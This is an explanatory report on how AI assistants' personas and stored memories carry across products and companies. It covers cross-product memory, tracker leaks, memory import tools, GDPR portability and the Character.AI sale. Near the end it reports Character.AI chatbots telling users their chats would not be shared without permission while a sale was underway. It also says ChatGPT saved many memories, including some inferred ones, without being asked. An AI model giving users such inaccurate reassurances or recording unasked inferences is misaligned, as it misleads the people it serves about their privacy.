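# Risks of a single AI persona persisting across many products and contexts

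## What does it mean for one AI persona to follow a person across products?

The largest technology companies now each offer a single AI assistant across many products. Amazon's Alexa works on speakers, televisions and tablets, and in Amazon's online store. Microsoft's Copilot works with Word, Excel and Outlook, and has its own app. Google's Gemini can search a user's email and calendar and, since 2026, give directions in some cars. Someone who uses several of one company's products may meet the same name, voice and manner in each, and what they typed in one may affect the reply they get in another.

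The familiar character and the record of past conversations have separate causes, so a company can carry either one into a new product without the other.

### Model, persona, memory and product

A *model* is the trained network that produces the text. A *persona* is the stable character an AI system presents through its name, voice, manner and apparent values. *Memory* is information about a user that a company stores after one conversation and supplies to the model in later ones. A *product* is any separate place where a person uses the assistant, such as a chat app, an office suite or a car.

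Most assistants store memory outside the model. *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, explains that software generally adds the conversation history to the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. This memory can also include more than the user's own remarks. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources.

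Any of the four can stay the same while another changes. Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon introduced in February 2025, combines more than 70 language models, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon customizes next-gen Alexa model with personality styles*. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* describes a routing system that picks the best model for each request, so different models may answer two questions asked a minute apart, under the same name and in the same voice. The personality can also change while the model stays the same. Grok, xAI's assistant, runs in Tesla cars, and Tesla's *Grok* page lets drivers choose among personalities ranging from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged".

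Sometimes a company replaces the persona in a product people already use. In April 2026, Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini in cars whose dashboards run its software. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) presented the change as an upgrade. Stored conversations can also outlast the app that collected them. When Microsoft moved people with personal accounts to an updated Copilot app in 2026, their chats moved with them.

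### Two questions and four cases

These arrangements differ in whether the character is the same across the products and whether the company shares memory between them. The examples in the table were all available in late 2026.

| | Memory shared | Memory separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Same character** | *Character and memory:* Alexa on an Echo speaker and in Amazon's store | *Character only:* Copilot in a work account and in a personal account |
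| **Different character** | *Memory only:* Alexa+ set to a different style on each device (an approximate fit) | *Neither:* Grok in a Tesla and Tesla Assist in the owner's phone app |

Amazon is the clearest example of a persona and its memory following a person together. *About Alexa for Shopping* describes "one AI assistant with shared memory", which keeps track of conversations across the website, the shopping app, Echo speakers, Fire tablets and Fire TV. At the launch in May 2026, Amazon said that conversations and preferences are shared in both directions between the shop and the home devices. In one of its examples, a customer researches detergent for a Bosch dishwasher on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, and later types an error code into the shop's search bar. The reply already takes the make of dishwasher into account. The assistant's abilities don't carry over as fully as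 its memory. A customer who asks Alexa in the online shop to turn on the living-room lights may have to switch to another Alexa app.

Microsoft's Copilot keeps the same character across personal and work accounts but separates their memory. A user can sign in to one app with either account or both, and switch between them. The name and icon are the same for both accounts, but Microsoft states that "data does not flow between them". Separate products can still share memory within the personal account, where Microsoft merged the chats of people who had been using two separate Copilot apps. Copilot can therefore belong in two cells of the table, depending on which pair of products one compares.

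Clear examples of shared memory without a shared character are harder to find. Alexa+ comes close. Amazon offers four styles for it (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy), and Android Authority reports that users can pick one in a device's settings. That suggests a household could have a curt Alexa in the kitchen and a gushing one in the bedroom, both using the same memory. But Amazon describes all four as the same Alexa, and the name and default voice do not change. A clearer example would be two personas that share one memory but have different names and apparent values.

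A Tesla owner has two unconnected assistants: Grok in the car and Tesla Assist, which answers questions in the phone app. Tesla says conversations with Grok remain anonymous to the company and aren't linked to the driver or the vehicle, so Tesla Assist should be unable to draw on them.

Until recently, Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, had a different name from Alexa and shared no memory with it, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Retires Rufus and Launches Alexa for Shopping* (2026). More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). On 13 May 2026, Amazon renamed Rufus and joined the two memories in the same release. The release reached US customers over about a week, moving them from "neither" to "character and memory" without their choosing a new assistant.

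Often a setting decides which case applies. A Tesla driver can sign in to Grok and sync past conversations across devices, or use a guest mode with no account, and can change the personality either way. (Tesla promises synced "history", which doesn't necessarily mean the model uses old conversations when it writes new replies.) Meta's assistant can draw on a person's Facebook and Instagram activity if that person has added those accounts to the same Accounts Center, a shared settings page, which they may have done years before the assistant existed.

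### Ana and the panic attacks

Ana, an invented user, tells an assistant in a messaging app that she has been having panic attacks. Over the following weeks, she finds the same assistant in her office software, a shopping app and her car.

The parts of her story are ordinary. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) announced that Meta AI could remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. In October 2026 Google connected Gemini in cars to the driver's mail, calendar and photos. *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) reports that a driver can say "Take me to my doctor's appointment", and Gemini will find the address in a calendar invitation and start the route. Although a calendar lookup isn't strictly memory, since it need not use anything from an earlier conversation, the effect on the driver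 is much the same, because a detail from one part of life turns up in another.

Suppose first that the persona's character and memory both follow Ana across products. When she asks for help with a presentation at work, the assistant suggests a shorter talk with a pause for breath halfway through. She might be grateful or horrified, depending on who can see her screen. The shopping app offers her a weighted blanket. In the car, the assistant reads a clinic's name aloud while a colleague sits beside her.

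Grant Blashki, a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes a milder case in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026). At the clinic, he asked an AI assistant about the possible causes of a child's rash. The answer was sensible, but it was followed by a question about whether the child was a patient or "one of your grandchildren". Blashki does have grandchildren, and was taken aback. This is one anecdote and nobody was harmed, but it shows a family detail appearing during a professional task.

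If only the character follows Ana, the office assistant has the name and manner she knows from the messaging app but no record of what she said there. Nothing can leak from the earlier chat, but she can still misjudge the assistant. She might assume it knows about her panic attacks and rely on advice that ignores them. Or, because the character is familiar, she might confide in it again, this time in a work account, where the disclosure may do her more harm. In Copilot's case, the employer's administrative and compliance controls apply to such an account.

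If only the memory carries over, Ana meets a shopping assistant with a different name and a brisk manner, and it recommends a book on anxiety. She has no reason to trust this character more than any other, but she also has no warning that it is connected to the messaging app.

With neither, she starts afresh each time and decides what to tell each assistant. She has to repeat herself, and the help is less tailored to her. For example, the assistant in the car cannot take into account that she would rather avoid a long tunnel.

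The comparison makes it possible to identify a problem's cause. A problem comes from the memory if it would remain after the shopping assistant was given a different name and voice, and from the persona if it would remain after the company wiped the memory. Some problems may occur only when both are present.

### Personality and personalization

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that works on data policy, draws a similar distinction in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*. It defines personalization as the features of an AI system that adapt to an individual user's preferences, behavior, history or context. Ways to personalize a system include memory, the user's own instructions, settings, and further training of the model. Personality means the system's own human-like traits and behaviors, such as being friendly, concise, humorous or skeptical. A persona is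 a named personality that stays stable over time.

Either can exist without the other. FPF's example of a designed personality is Anthropic's instruction to its model Claude Opus 4 to skip flattery and answer directly. The instruction applies to every user and requires no information about any of them.

The second part of FPF's series lists the risks of personalization and personality separately. Personalization exposes more data to third parties, allows more intimate inferences, makes products harder to stop using and can reinforce a user's existing views. The risks of personality include emotional dependency, delusions fed by a flattering system, and the impersonation of real people. Privacy appears on both lists, for different reasons. A personalized system can leak stored data, for instance by including a user's health status in a message to a colleague, which is close to Ana's situation.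 A human-like manner can make people less guarded, so that they disclose more.

FPF also expects personality and stored personal data to reinforce each other. Replies that use remembered details can give the mistaken impression that the system understands and cares, and a character that expresses sadness when the user stops confiding encourages the user to share more details for the system to remember. FPF is reasoning about plausible harms and does not measure how often they occur. It also considers systems one at a time. The four cases are a way to ask the further question of whether a personality or a store of personal data carries over from one product to the next.

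The distinction is less clear when the character itself adapts to the user. FPF mentions a system that takes on an English accent because the user's internet address is in London. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) treats the assistant's "personality" as something that can change with the user's guidance, and a chosen Alexa style fits both sides of the distinction. What matters for Ana is whether she would recognize the character elsewhere.

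### Why companies and users want it

The benefit companies cite most is that users repeat themselves less. Microsoft's *Unlock the power of personalization* lists this first among the advantages of Copilot's memory, ahead of better-tailored replies, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about ChatGPT. Amazon had seen customers begin shopping on one device and start over on another. There is also a safety argument in cars, since a driver can ask aloud for a flight's gate number instead of searching a phone for it.

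An assistant can give some kinds of help only if it has a record of the user. FPF describes a tutor that tracks which concepts a student has mastered and adjusts its explanations, and it notes that some researchers think a mental health system cannot work without a deep understanding of its user. A constant character may also be valuable in itself to people who rely on an assistant every day. Amazon says that Alexa's familiar voice and personality have become part of many customers' daily lives. Ana, too, might prefer not to have to explain the panic attacks again.

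Companies also have commercial reasons to personalize. FPF thinks they are mainly responding to user demand, but adds that personalization can lengthen sessions, raise the share of visits that end in a purchase and give a company an edge over its rivals. Critics see the same features as surveillance. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argues instead that personalization serves consumers' choice and autonomy. Most of the claims about convenience come from the companies that sell the assistants. They support these claims with invented examples, like the dishwasher, that show what a shared memory can do when everything goes well.

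## How does what a person tells an assistant reach a company's other products?

Ana's remark about her panic attacks is stored outside the model. It can affect a reply in the shopping app only if software puts it back into the model's *context window*, the text the model can read when it writes its next reply.

### From a remark to a later reply

The next step after the conversation is extraction, in which software turns something the user said into a memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced this step in the records of real ChatGPT users. In the version they studied, the model could save a short note about the user while it answered, by calling an internal tool named "bio". When one person asked for help with questions to put to a potential employer, ChatGPT saved a note that the person was preparing for a job interview. Ana's note might read "User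 has been having panic attacks."

ChatGPT stores these notes separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the note. When Ana next asks for something, the software selects what to retrieve. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context is likely to help. The software then adds the selected text to the prompt, usually in the *system prompt*, the instructions and background text that come before the conversation and that users rarely see. The model reads the note along with her new question before replying.

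A memory can change a reply without appearing in it. For example, ChatGPT may use a user's saved diet or location to word a web search for restaurants. A "Sources" list below some replies shows which past chats, files or emails contributed, but OpenAI cautions that it may be incomplete.

These steps can work even if the second conversation takes place in a different product from the first. A shopping app can insert a note that came from a messaging app if both can read the same store, and the user's account normally connects them. Amazon describes this arrangement for Alexa and its shop. An assistant can also read another product's data directly, by searching a mailbox or photo library, or send information to another service to complete a task, and Google's Gemini does both.

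### Saved lists, past chats and rewritten profiles

ChatGPT has used several memory designs since 2024, starting with a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the latest design, ChatGPT added to this list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Users could review, change or delete each entry. But entries went out of date, so ChatGPT might still suggest restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home.

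In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well, so it can use details that nobody chose to save. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when suggesting lunch. OpenAI combined this feature with a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that goes through the chat history and picks out what might be useful later.

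The system that OpenAI released in June 2026 relies mainly on that background process. It combines information from many conversations into a profile and updates it, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in the company's tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests mostly measure whether the model uses a memory where it helps. An instruction not to mention something counts as a preference, but OpenAI describes no test of whether ChatGPT leaves out a true, private detail without being told to.

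A rewritten profile is also harder to inspect than a list, because users see a summary that may omit details. If Ana selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT should bring up the panic attacks less often, but the chats where she described them remain. To remove the information, she has to delete it from the summary and any saved memories, delete every chat and file that contains it, and disconnect any app where it appears. Turning memory off doesn't delete her chats, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory back on.

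With project-only memory, chats inside a project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats can't draw on them. Ana could keep her health questions in such a project. She could also use a temporary chat, which never adds to memory, or lock a chat so that new messages in it don't affect her other conversations. Each option works only if she uses it before saying anything sensitive. Locking a chat, for example, doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from it.

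The defaults vary by account. OpenAI turns the newer memory off by default in its healthcare product and in business workspaces for regulated data, but its help page gives no default for personal accounts. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the profile had replaced the saved list as the standard design, although users could switch back.

### Mail, photos and bank accounts

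An assistant can learn about a person from sources other than chats. In January 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a US trial of a feature that connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data. Google left it off by default, according to Search Engine Roundtable, and users who turn it on choose which apps to link.

Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* now also lists Calendar, Drive, Chat, Maps, Shopping, contacts and Google Wallet, which can include information about linked bank accounts. Gemini makes inferences from all this data. For example, it can use Google Photos to work out a person's interests, their relationships to the people in the pictures and where they have been, partly by matching their face with locations and times. Google acknowledges that the data may concern race, religion or health. Ana might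 never mention her panic attacks to Gemini, but an appointment email from a clinic could reveal them. Gemini also gets access to any new kinds of data that later appear in an app she has connected.

Gemini also sends data from connected apps to other services when a task needs them, such as Maps for directions, and Google can then use that data to improve its products. Sattelberg (2026) reported in October, in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, that Google would also use such data for advertising if a user had Personal Intelligence on.

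Google also uses some of the data to train its models, which many people use. This is separate from memory, which supplies Ana's details to her own later conversations. Google says it does not train generative models directly on a user's inbox, files or photo library. But if the user's activity setting is on, it does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini draws from them while answering, and the "summary" of a short email may be the entire email.

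Google is connecting its Gemini assistant to its search engine. *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced on 23 November that users could connect more of their data to AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, which could already use Gmail, Calendar and Photos. Wallet was added first, and the Gemini app was due within weeks. Ideas a person explores in either Gemini or AI Mode will then carry over to the other, according to *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (Newsroom America, 2026). If Ana opts in, a conversation with Gemini about panic attacks could affect the answers she gets from Search. Google plans to add an icon below personalized answers that shows what context AI Mode used.

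The settings for all this are separate. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete what is already in Gemini's activity record or change the Memory setting, which controls the use of past chats. In November, Gemini gained a "Memory summary" that users can edit. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) describes it as a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations.

The data an assistant can draw on depends largely on which other products its maker runs. Google has mail, maps and payments, and Meta has social accounts.

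Google is also planning a memory that the company itself could not read. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a cloud system that isolates personal data so that only the user can access it. The system has so far erased everything when a task ends, but in September 2026 Google announced that it would add lasting memory that works across devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, explains that the memory would sit in encrypted storage, with the keys only on the user's devices. When a model needs something from it, the device would open an encrypted channel to an isolated part of the server. The server would temporarily decrypt the data, handle the request, save anything new and encrypt it all again. Google suggests that someone could view assembly instructions through smart glasses and later bring them up on a laptop, though it does not yet offer this.

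If the design works as Google describes, it would keep Ana's memories from Google's staff and from anyone who broke into the servers. That alone would not keep a health detail out of her work, because the design is meant to make the same context available wherever she uses the assistant.

### What ChatGPT stored about real users

Two studies of exported ChatGPT records show what its memory system collected. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The users requested their records under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated them. The records contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

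ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a detected request. The user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory" in only 84 cases. This kind of keyword search can miss requests that are worded differently, and the phrases the paper lists are all English, although 30 of the users wrote mainly in other languages. Zaman and Hoque searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and found almost the same share, with 95.36% of the 7,051 memories in their study created automatically.

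OpenAI's documentation allowed for automatic saving, but has not always made this clear. On one help page, OpenAI still defines saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, while on its main page it adds that ChatGPT may save useful context itself. A user who read only the first page would expect far fewer saved memories.

Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label what the memories contained. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and about 7% as containing data that the law treats as especially sensitive, most often health information. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, even though OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. The labels are rough, however. When two of the researchers checked 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other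 88% of the time and with the model only 74%.

The model also labelled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information. This category was very broad, covering any preference, goal, intention or belief. It included a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions, and a note that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Desires were the most common type, appearing in 73% of the psychological memories, while emotions appeared in 14%. Human checkers agreed with these labels 93% of the time, so the 52% figure is fairly reliable.

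The study's abstract describes 84% of the memories as "directly grounded" in what users said. This figure measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories, so a memory that repeats an earlier mistake could seem better grounded than it is. The overlap was 47% when each memory was compared with only the message that triggered it. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories stated or paraphrased something in the user's history and that another 14% followed from it logically. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable guess that the user had not confirmed. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see.

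The researchers also built a tool that warns users what a system might remember and suggests less revealing wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated nearly all the new versions less revealing. But the tool leaves the work to the user, and Ana may not want to rewrite her questions during a panic attack.

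Zaman and Hoque focused on health. They collected 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 766 of whom had stored memories. Llama 3.3, which they used to label the memories, tagged 41.11% as health disclosures, but 62% of the tagged entries contained details such as age, gender or occupation, which matter to health only in some circumstances. Symptoms accounted for 125 entries. Another 135, just under 2% of all memories, concerned stigmatized conditions, which would include Ana's panic attacks.

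The 41% figure also conflicts with the study's risk scores. The model gave 5,760 of the 7,051 memories the lowest score, meant for text that contains no personal health data or is entirely general. Only about 18% scored higher, so more than half of the entries the model tagged as health disclosures must have received the lowest score. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 of the model's judgments and accepted 94%, but this does not resolve the conflict.

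High-risk material made up 3.63% of ChatGPT's memories and 3.62% of conversations, so the paper's figures do not support its claim that ChatGPT disproportionately keeps high-risk health information. The paper makes a better case that saving a remark can change its meaning. A question about a current cough can become a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", and the note may remain after the cough has gone. The personal details in the paper's examples are invented to protect the people involved.

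Neither study examined how ChatGPT used the memories in later replies, so they show what it kept but not how often it used a memory in the wrong setting. Both also examined the older list of saved memories. The newer system may store more or less, and outsiders will find this harder to check because the records users can export no longer seem to include individual memories.

### Conversations that reach outside trackers

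Parts of a conversation can also leave the company through trackers, which many websites and apps contain. Trackers are code from other companies that records what visitors do, often for advertising. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, most of them at the IMDEA Networks institute in Spain, examined nine leading AI chat services. They found trackers or other code from 44 outside organizations. Every product had at least one advertising or tracking service.

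Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent third parties conversation URLs, titles, prompts or screenshots. They often included a persistent identifier that could link this material to a particular user. Several services also let anyone with a conversation's URL open it, so a tracker that received the URL could read the whole conversation.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found similar leaks, including users' exact words and registered email addresses. Many appeared to be accidental. Chat services often summarize a conversation in the title of its web page, and trackers collect page titles automatically. If Ana's chat is titled "Coping with panic attacks", an advertising company could receive those words even though no one decided to send them.

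With memory, the assistant's maker keeps the remark and uses it to shape later replies to Ana. A tracker sends part of the conversation to a different company while she is still using the site, and it can do so even if the assistant has no memory and exists in only one product. Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers start only after a user accepts non-essential cookies. Memory settings control what the assistant can use later, so Ana could turn memory off and still have the title of her chat reach an advertiser.

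## Can a user take the memory, or the persona, to another company?

A user can copy much of an assistant's memory to a rival company's assistant, though the copy loses some information. The persona is harder to move because much of it comes from the model, which stays with the old company.

### How the import tools work

In March 2026, Anthropic and Google each released a tool for people switching from a rival. Both transfer memory by copying and pasting. Anthropic supplies a prompt that asks the old assistant to list every memory it has stored and anything else it has learned from past conversations. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, then pastes the reply into Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, Claude extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries, which the user can review.

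Jimenez (2026) complained in *Claude Import Memory Is Just a Prompt, Not a Migration* that anyone could have imported memory this way in 2023. That fairly describes the engineering, but most people would not have thought to write the prompt. The prompt asks for the user's own words where possible, and covers instructions about tone, personal details such as family and location, current projects, and corrections to the assistant's behavior.

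The prompt also tells the old assistant to leave nothing out and to confirm that the list is complete. The same model writes both the list and the confirmation, and it can list only the memories that the software has placed in its context window. Mem, a company whose assistant accepts pasted memories in the same way, warns users that the old assistant can summarize only the history available to it.

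Google's tool for Gemini uses the same method and saves the pasted text as a new chat. Users can also download their entire chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the file, according to Google's help page, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Each file can be up to 5 GB, and a user can upload five a day. The tool is for adults with personal accounts. The help page lists it as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces the same tool to British users.

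Mistral AI, a French company, advertises memory import and export for its assistant Le Chat, and The Decoder reports that it accepts memories from ChatGPT. OpenAI lets people download their conversations, but its guide to ChatGPT's memory describes no import tool. Microsoft's Copilot can export chats with the time and author of each message, according to Portable AI Memory's *Microsoft / Copilot*, part of a project to create a common file format for such records.

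| Assistant | Bringing memory in | Taking memory out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Prompt and paste | Memory as text; download of chats |
| Gemini | Prompt and paste; upload of whole chats | Ask the assistant to list it |
| Le Chat | Import tool | Export tool |
| ChatGPT | No tool in its memory guide | Ask the assistant to list it; download of chats |
| Copilot | Unclear | Download of chats |

Users can export an assistant's memory by asking for it, even if the company has built no export tool. 9to5Mac points out that people can use Anthropic's prompt to switch in any direction between assistants that have memory.

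### What the copy leaves out

Suppose Ana gives Anthropic's prompt to the assistant in her messaging app. The prompt specifies that each entry should start with the date the assistant saved it, "if available", followed by the content. One line of the reply might be "[4 March 2026] - User has been having panic attacks."

The format does not record where the memory came from. The line would look the same whether Ana described the attacks herself or the old assistant guessed at them from a question about breathing exercises. The study of donated ChatGPT records by Dash and colleagues found that a small share of memories had only weak support in the user's history. An import would turn such a guess into a plain statement, and the new company would have no conversation to check it against. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, makes a similar complaint about Google's launch demonstration,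 in which the pasted text describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Gaertner argues that such a log contains more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what the user said.

The transferred memory also loses its setting. Ana told a messaging assistant about her panic attacks late at night, among chats with friends, but nothing in the line indicates that the new assistant should keep the subject out of her work. Anthropic offers its import tool on personal plans and on Team and Enterprise plans, which employers buy, so Ana could paste years of private memories into an account that her employer manages.

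Anthropic reduces this risk by designing Claude's memory to focus on work, so Claude may not keep unrelated personal details. But the prompt asks for personal details, and Ana will have sent them to Anthropic whether or not Claude keeps them. Anthropic suggests editing the prompt to exclude sensitive information, so Ana could tell the old assistant to leave out her health. She would still need to check the reply and delete any mention of her health before pasting it.

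Corrections may carry over only in part. The prompt covers corrections to the assistant's behavior, such as an instruction to stop apologizing. A factual correction carries over if the old system updated its notes, but the list may also include the outdated entry. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option leaves the source in place, so a request to list everything could bring the subject back without the instruction to avoid it.

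Later deletions do not carry over. Mem calls the pasted text a snapshot, with no ongoing connection between the two services. If Ana recovers from her panic attacks and deletes every mention of them at the old company, the new assistant will still have its entry from March. Importing a memory does not delete the original either, so if she deletes only the new assistant's entry, the old company will still have its copy.

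Google's file upload preserves more. A full chat shows what Ana asked and how the assistant replied, so a reader could distinguish the assistant's guesses from what Ana disclosed. The upload also gives Google far more material, including anything the old assistant never saved as a memory. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, which includes training its models. Users can delete a single imported chat or a whole batch. Uploading a newer file adds new conversations and overwrites the earlier copies, but Google does not promise to remove a chat the user has since deleted elsewhere.

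### Moving a character

The marketing for these tools makes it easy to confuse the memory with the character. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that a newcomer's first conversation "feels like your hundredth". The company's help page, however, calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate them. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* lists the user's preferred tone among the things that had seemed stuck in one assistant.

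Some of the tone carries over. If Ana had asked for short replies without exclamation marks, the prompt will collect that instruction and Claude can follow it. But she never had to ask for most of what she recognizes in the old assistant, such as its sense of humor, its readiness to disagree with her and the subjects it avoids. These come from the model's training and the company's system prompt, neither of which is in her memory file, and the spoken voice is part of the company's product.

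Even moving between accounts at the same company can leave a user's adjustments behind. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that someone with two accounts can upload the chats from one as a reference file in the other. This does not transfer memories, custom instructions or GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customize for particular purposes. The user has to set these up again by hand, although the same models are available in both accounts.

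People attached to a particular character have tried to rebuild it elsewhere. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some distressed users tried to recreate its manner on other companies' models. Users who rebuild a character usually write a description of its name, habits of speech and attitudes, and add a history of the relationship and samples of old conversations. They then give all this to the new model as standing instructions or as a file.

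A persona's name, favorite phrases and shared history with the user carry over well because they are text. The new model can also imitate a style from samples, but its own habits are likely to show on topics the samples don't cover. Its own limits on what it will discuss also still apply. The only evidence from attempts to move a persona is anecdotes from users, who disagree about how close the copies came, so it can't establish how much of a character survives.

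A good copy of a persona could still mislead the user who made it. If Ana gives the new assistant the old one's name and manner, she may go on confiding in it as before, even though a different company now stores what she types and may have different rules on using it for training and advertising.

### Lock-in and the easily copied profile

Being able to move memory helps users because it makes leaving easier. An assistant becomes more useful as it stores more information about a person, so switching to a rival gets harder over time, even if the rival is better. Sanglaji, in *Make the switch*, Google's launch announcement for its tool, described starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you as "daunting". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* argues that, as the models become more alike, companies will compete increasingly over this stored context.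 Some companies have more reason to cooperate than others. When Google launched its tool, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and Gemini had 750 million monthly users, so Google had more to gain from helping people leave ChatGPT than OpenAI had from helping people leave Gemini.

Making it easier to leave might also protect privacy. A user who dislikes a company's new advertising policy can object more credibly if leaving does not mean losing two years of context. An export may also help users who plan to stay, since a plain list of memories can reveal entries that the company's summary omits.

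The objection is that the same list makes an intimate profile easy to copy. Someone with a few minutes at Ana's unlocked laptop would once have had to search through months of chats to learn about her health. Now one prompt may produce a page of text about her family circumstances, worries and plans, which that person could paste anywhere. They need only an open chat window to use the prompt, whereas OpenAI requires anyone downloading a full ChatGPT archive to be signed in to the account that requested it and to wait for the file.

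Each move also leaves the profile with one more company. After Ana switches, both companies have her memories until she deletes the first set, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Advertisers have an interest in the second copy, and MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicted that the imports would affect them substantially.

Removing the import buttons would do little to stop a partner from snooping on a user's laptop, since the prompt asking the assistant to list everything it knows works without them. A company could require a password before the assistant answers that prompt, which would hinder the partner but barely slow down a user who wants to leave. Only deleting the memory at the old company gets rid of the duplicate copy, and neither Anthropic's nor Google's import steps include this.

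### The right to data portability

Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to obtain the personal data they have "provided to" a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly to the second, where this is technically feasible. The right applies when a company processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or on a contract with them.

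The dispute is over the word "provided". In guidelines revised in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpret it broadly, to cover both what a person types in and what a company observes as the person uses a service, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. They exclude what the company infers or derives from that data, such as a credit score or a user profile.

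Article 20 clearly covers Ana's messages about her panic attacks. A saved note that she "has been having panic attacks" is less certain because software wrote it, but she would have a good argument for including it, since it repeats what she said. If an assistant had worked out her condition from a clinic's email and her location, Article 20 probably would not cover that conclusion. The continuously rewritten profiles that now replace saved lists are the hardest case, because one sentence can combine what the user said with what the software concluded. The guidelines are older than these systems and do not address them.

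Article 15 of the GDPR separately lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, which can include inferences. It does not give them the same right to take that data to a competitor in a form the competitor's software can use. The import prompts are broader in one way, because users can request everything the assistant has learned, including inferences. But the model generates the reply, and a user cannot treat it as a complete legal response from the company.

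Article 20 also does not oblige a rival to accept the data, because its duties fall on the company that holds it. Google can therefore leave Europe out of its import tool without breaching the article. Transferring the data does not delete the original, so a user who wants it deleted must ask separately. The transfer also must not harm other people's rights, and an assistant's memory often includes information about other people. Ana's assistant may have stored that her sister has the same condition, though her sister never agreed to tell either company.

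### The sale of Character.AI

Memory can also pass to another company without the user choosing to move it. Character.AI lets people create characters with distinct personalities and talk to characters made by others. Its owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), sought to sell or license all or most of its assets.

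The sale includes parts of the service that users cannot export themselves. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million. The purchase includes the brand, the apps and the AI models, and users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Disney separately won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Someone attached to a character may welcome this continuity, but it also gives the new owner every private conversation they had with that character.

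The company had made conflicting statements about whether this could happen. It told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but a clause in the same policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allowed it to disclose certain information in a merger or a sale of assets. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

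The characters gave a clearer but less accurate answer than the policy. According to the Trustee's filing, when someone asked whether their conversations would be shared, the chatbot replied "Not without your explicit permission" and described itself as a safe, confidential space. A user who relied on the character rather than the policy would have had no reason to expect a sale.

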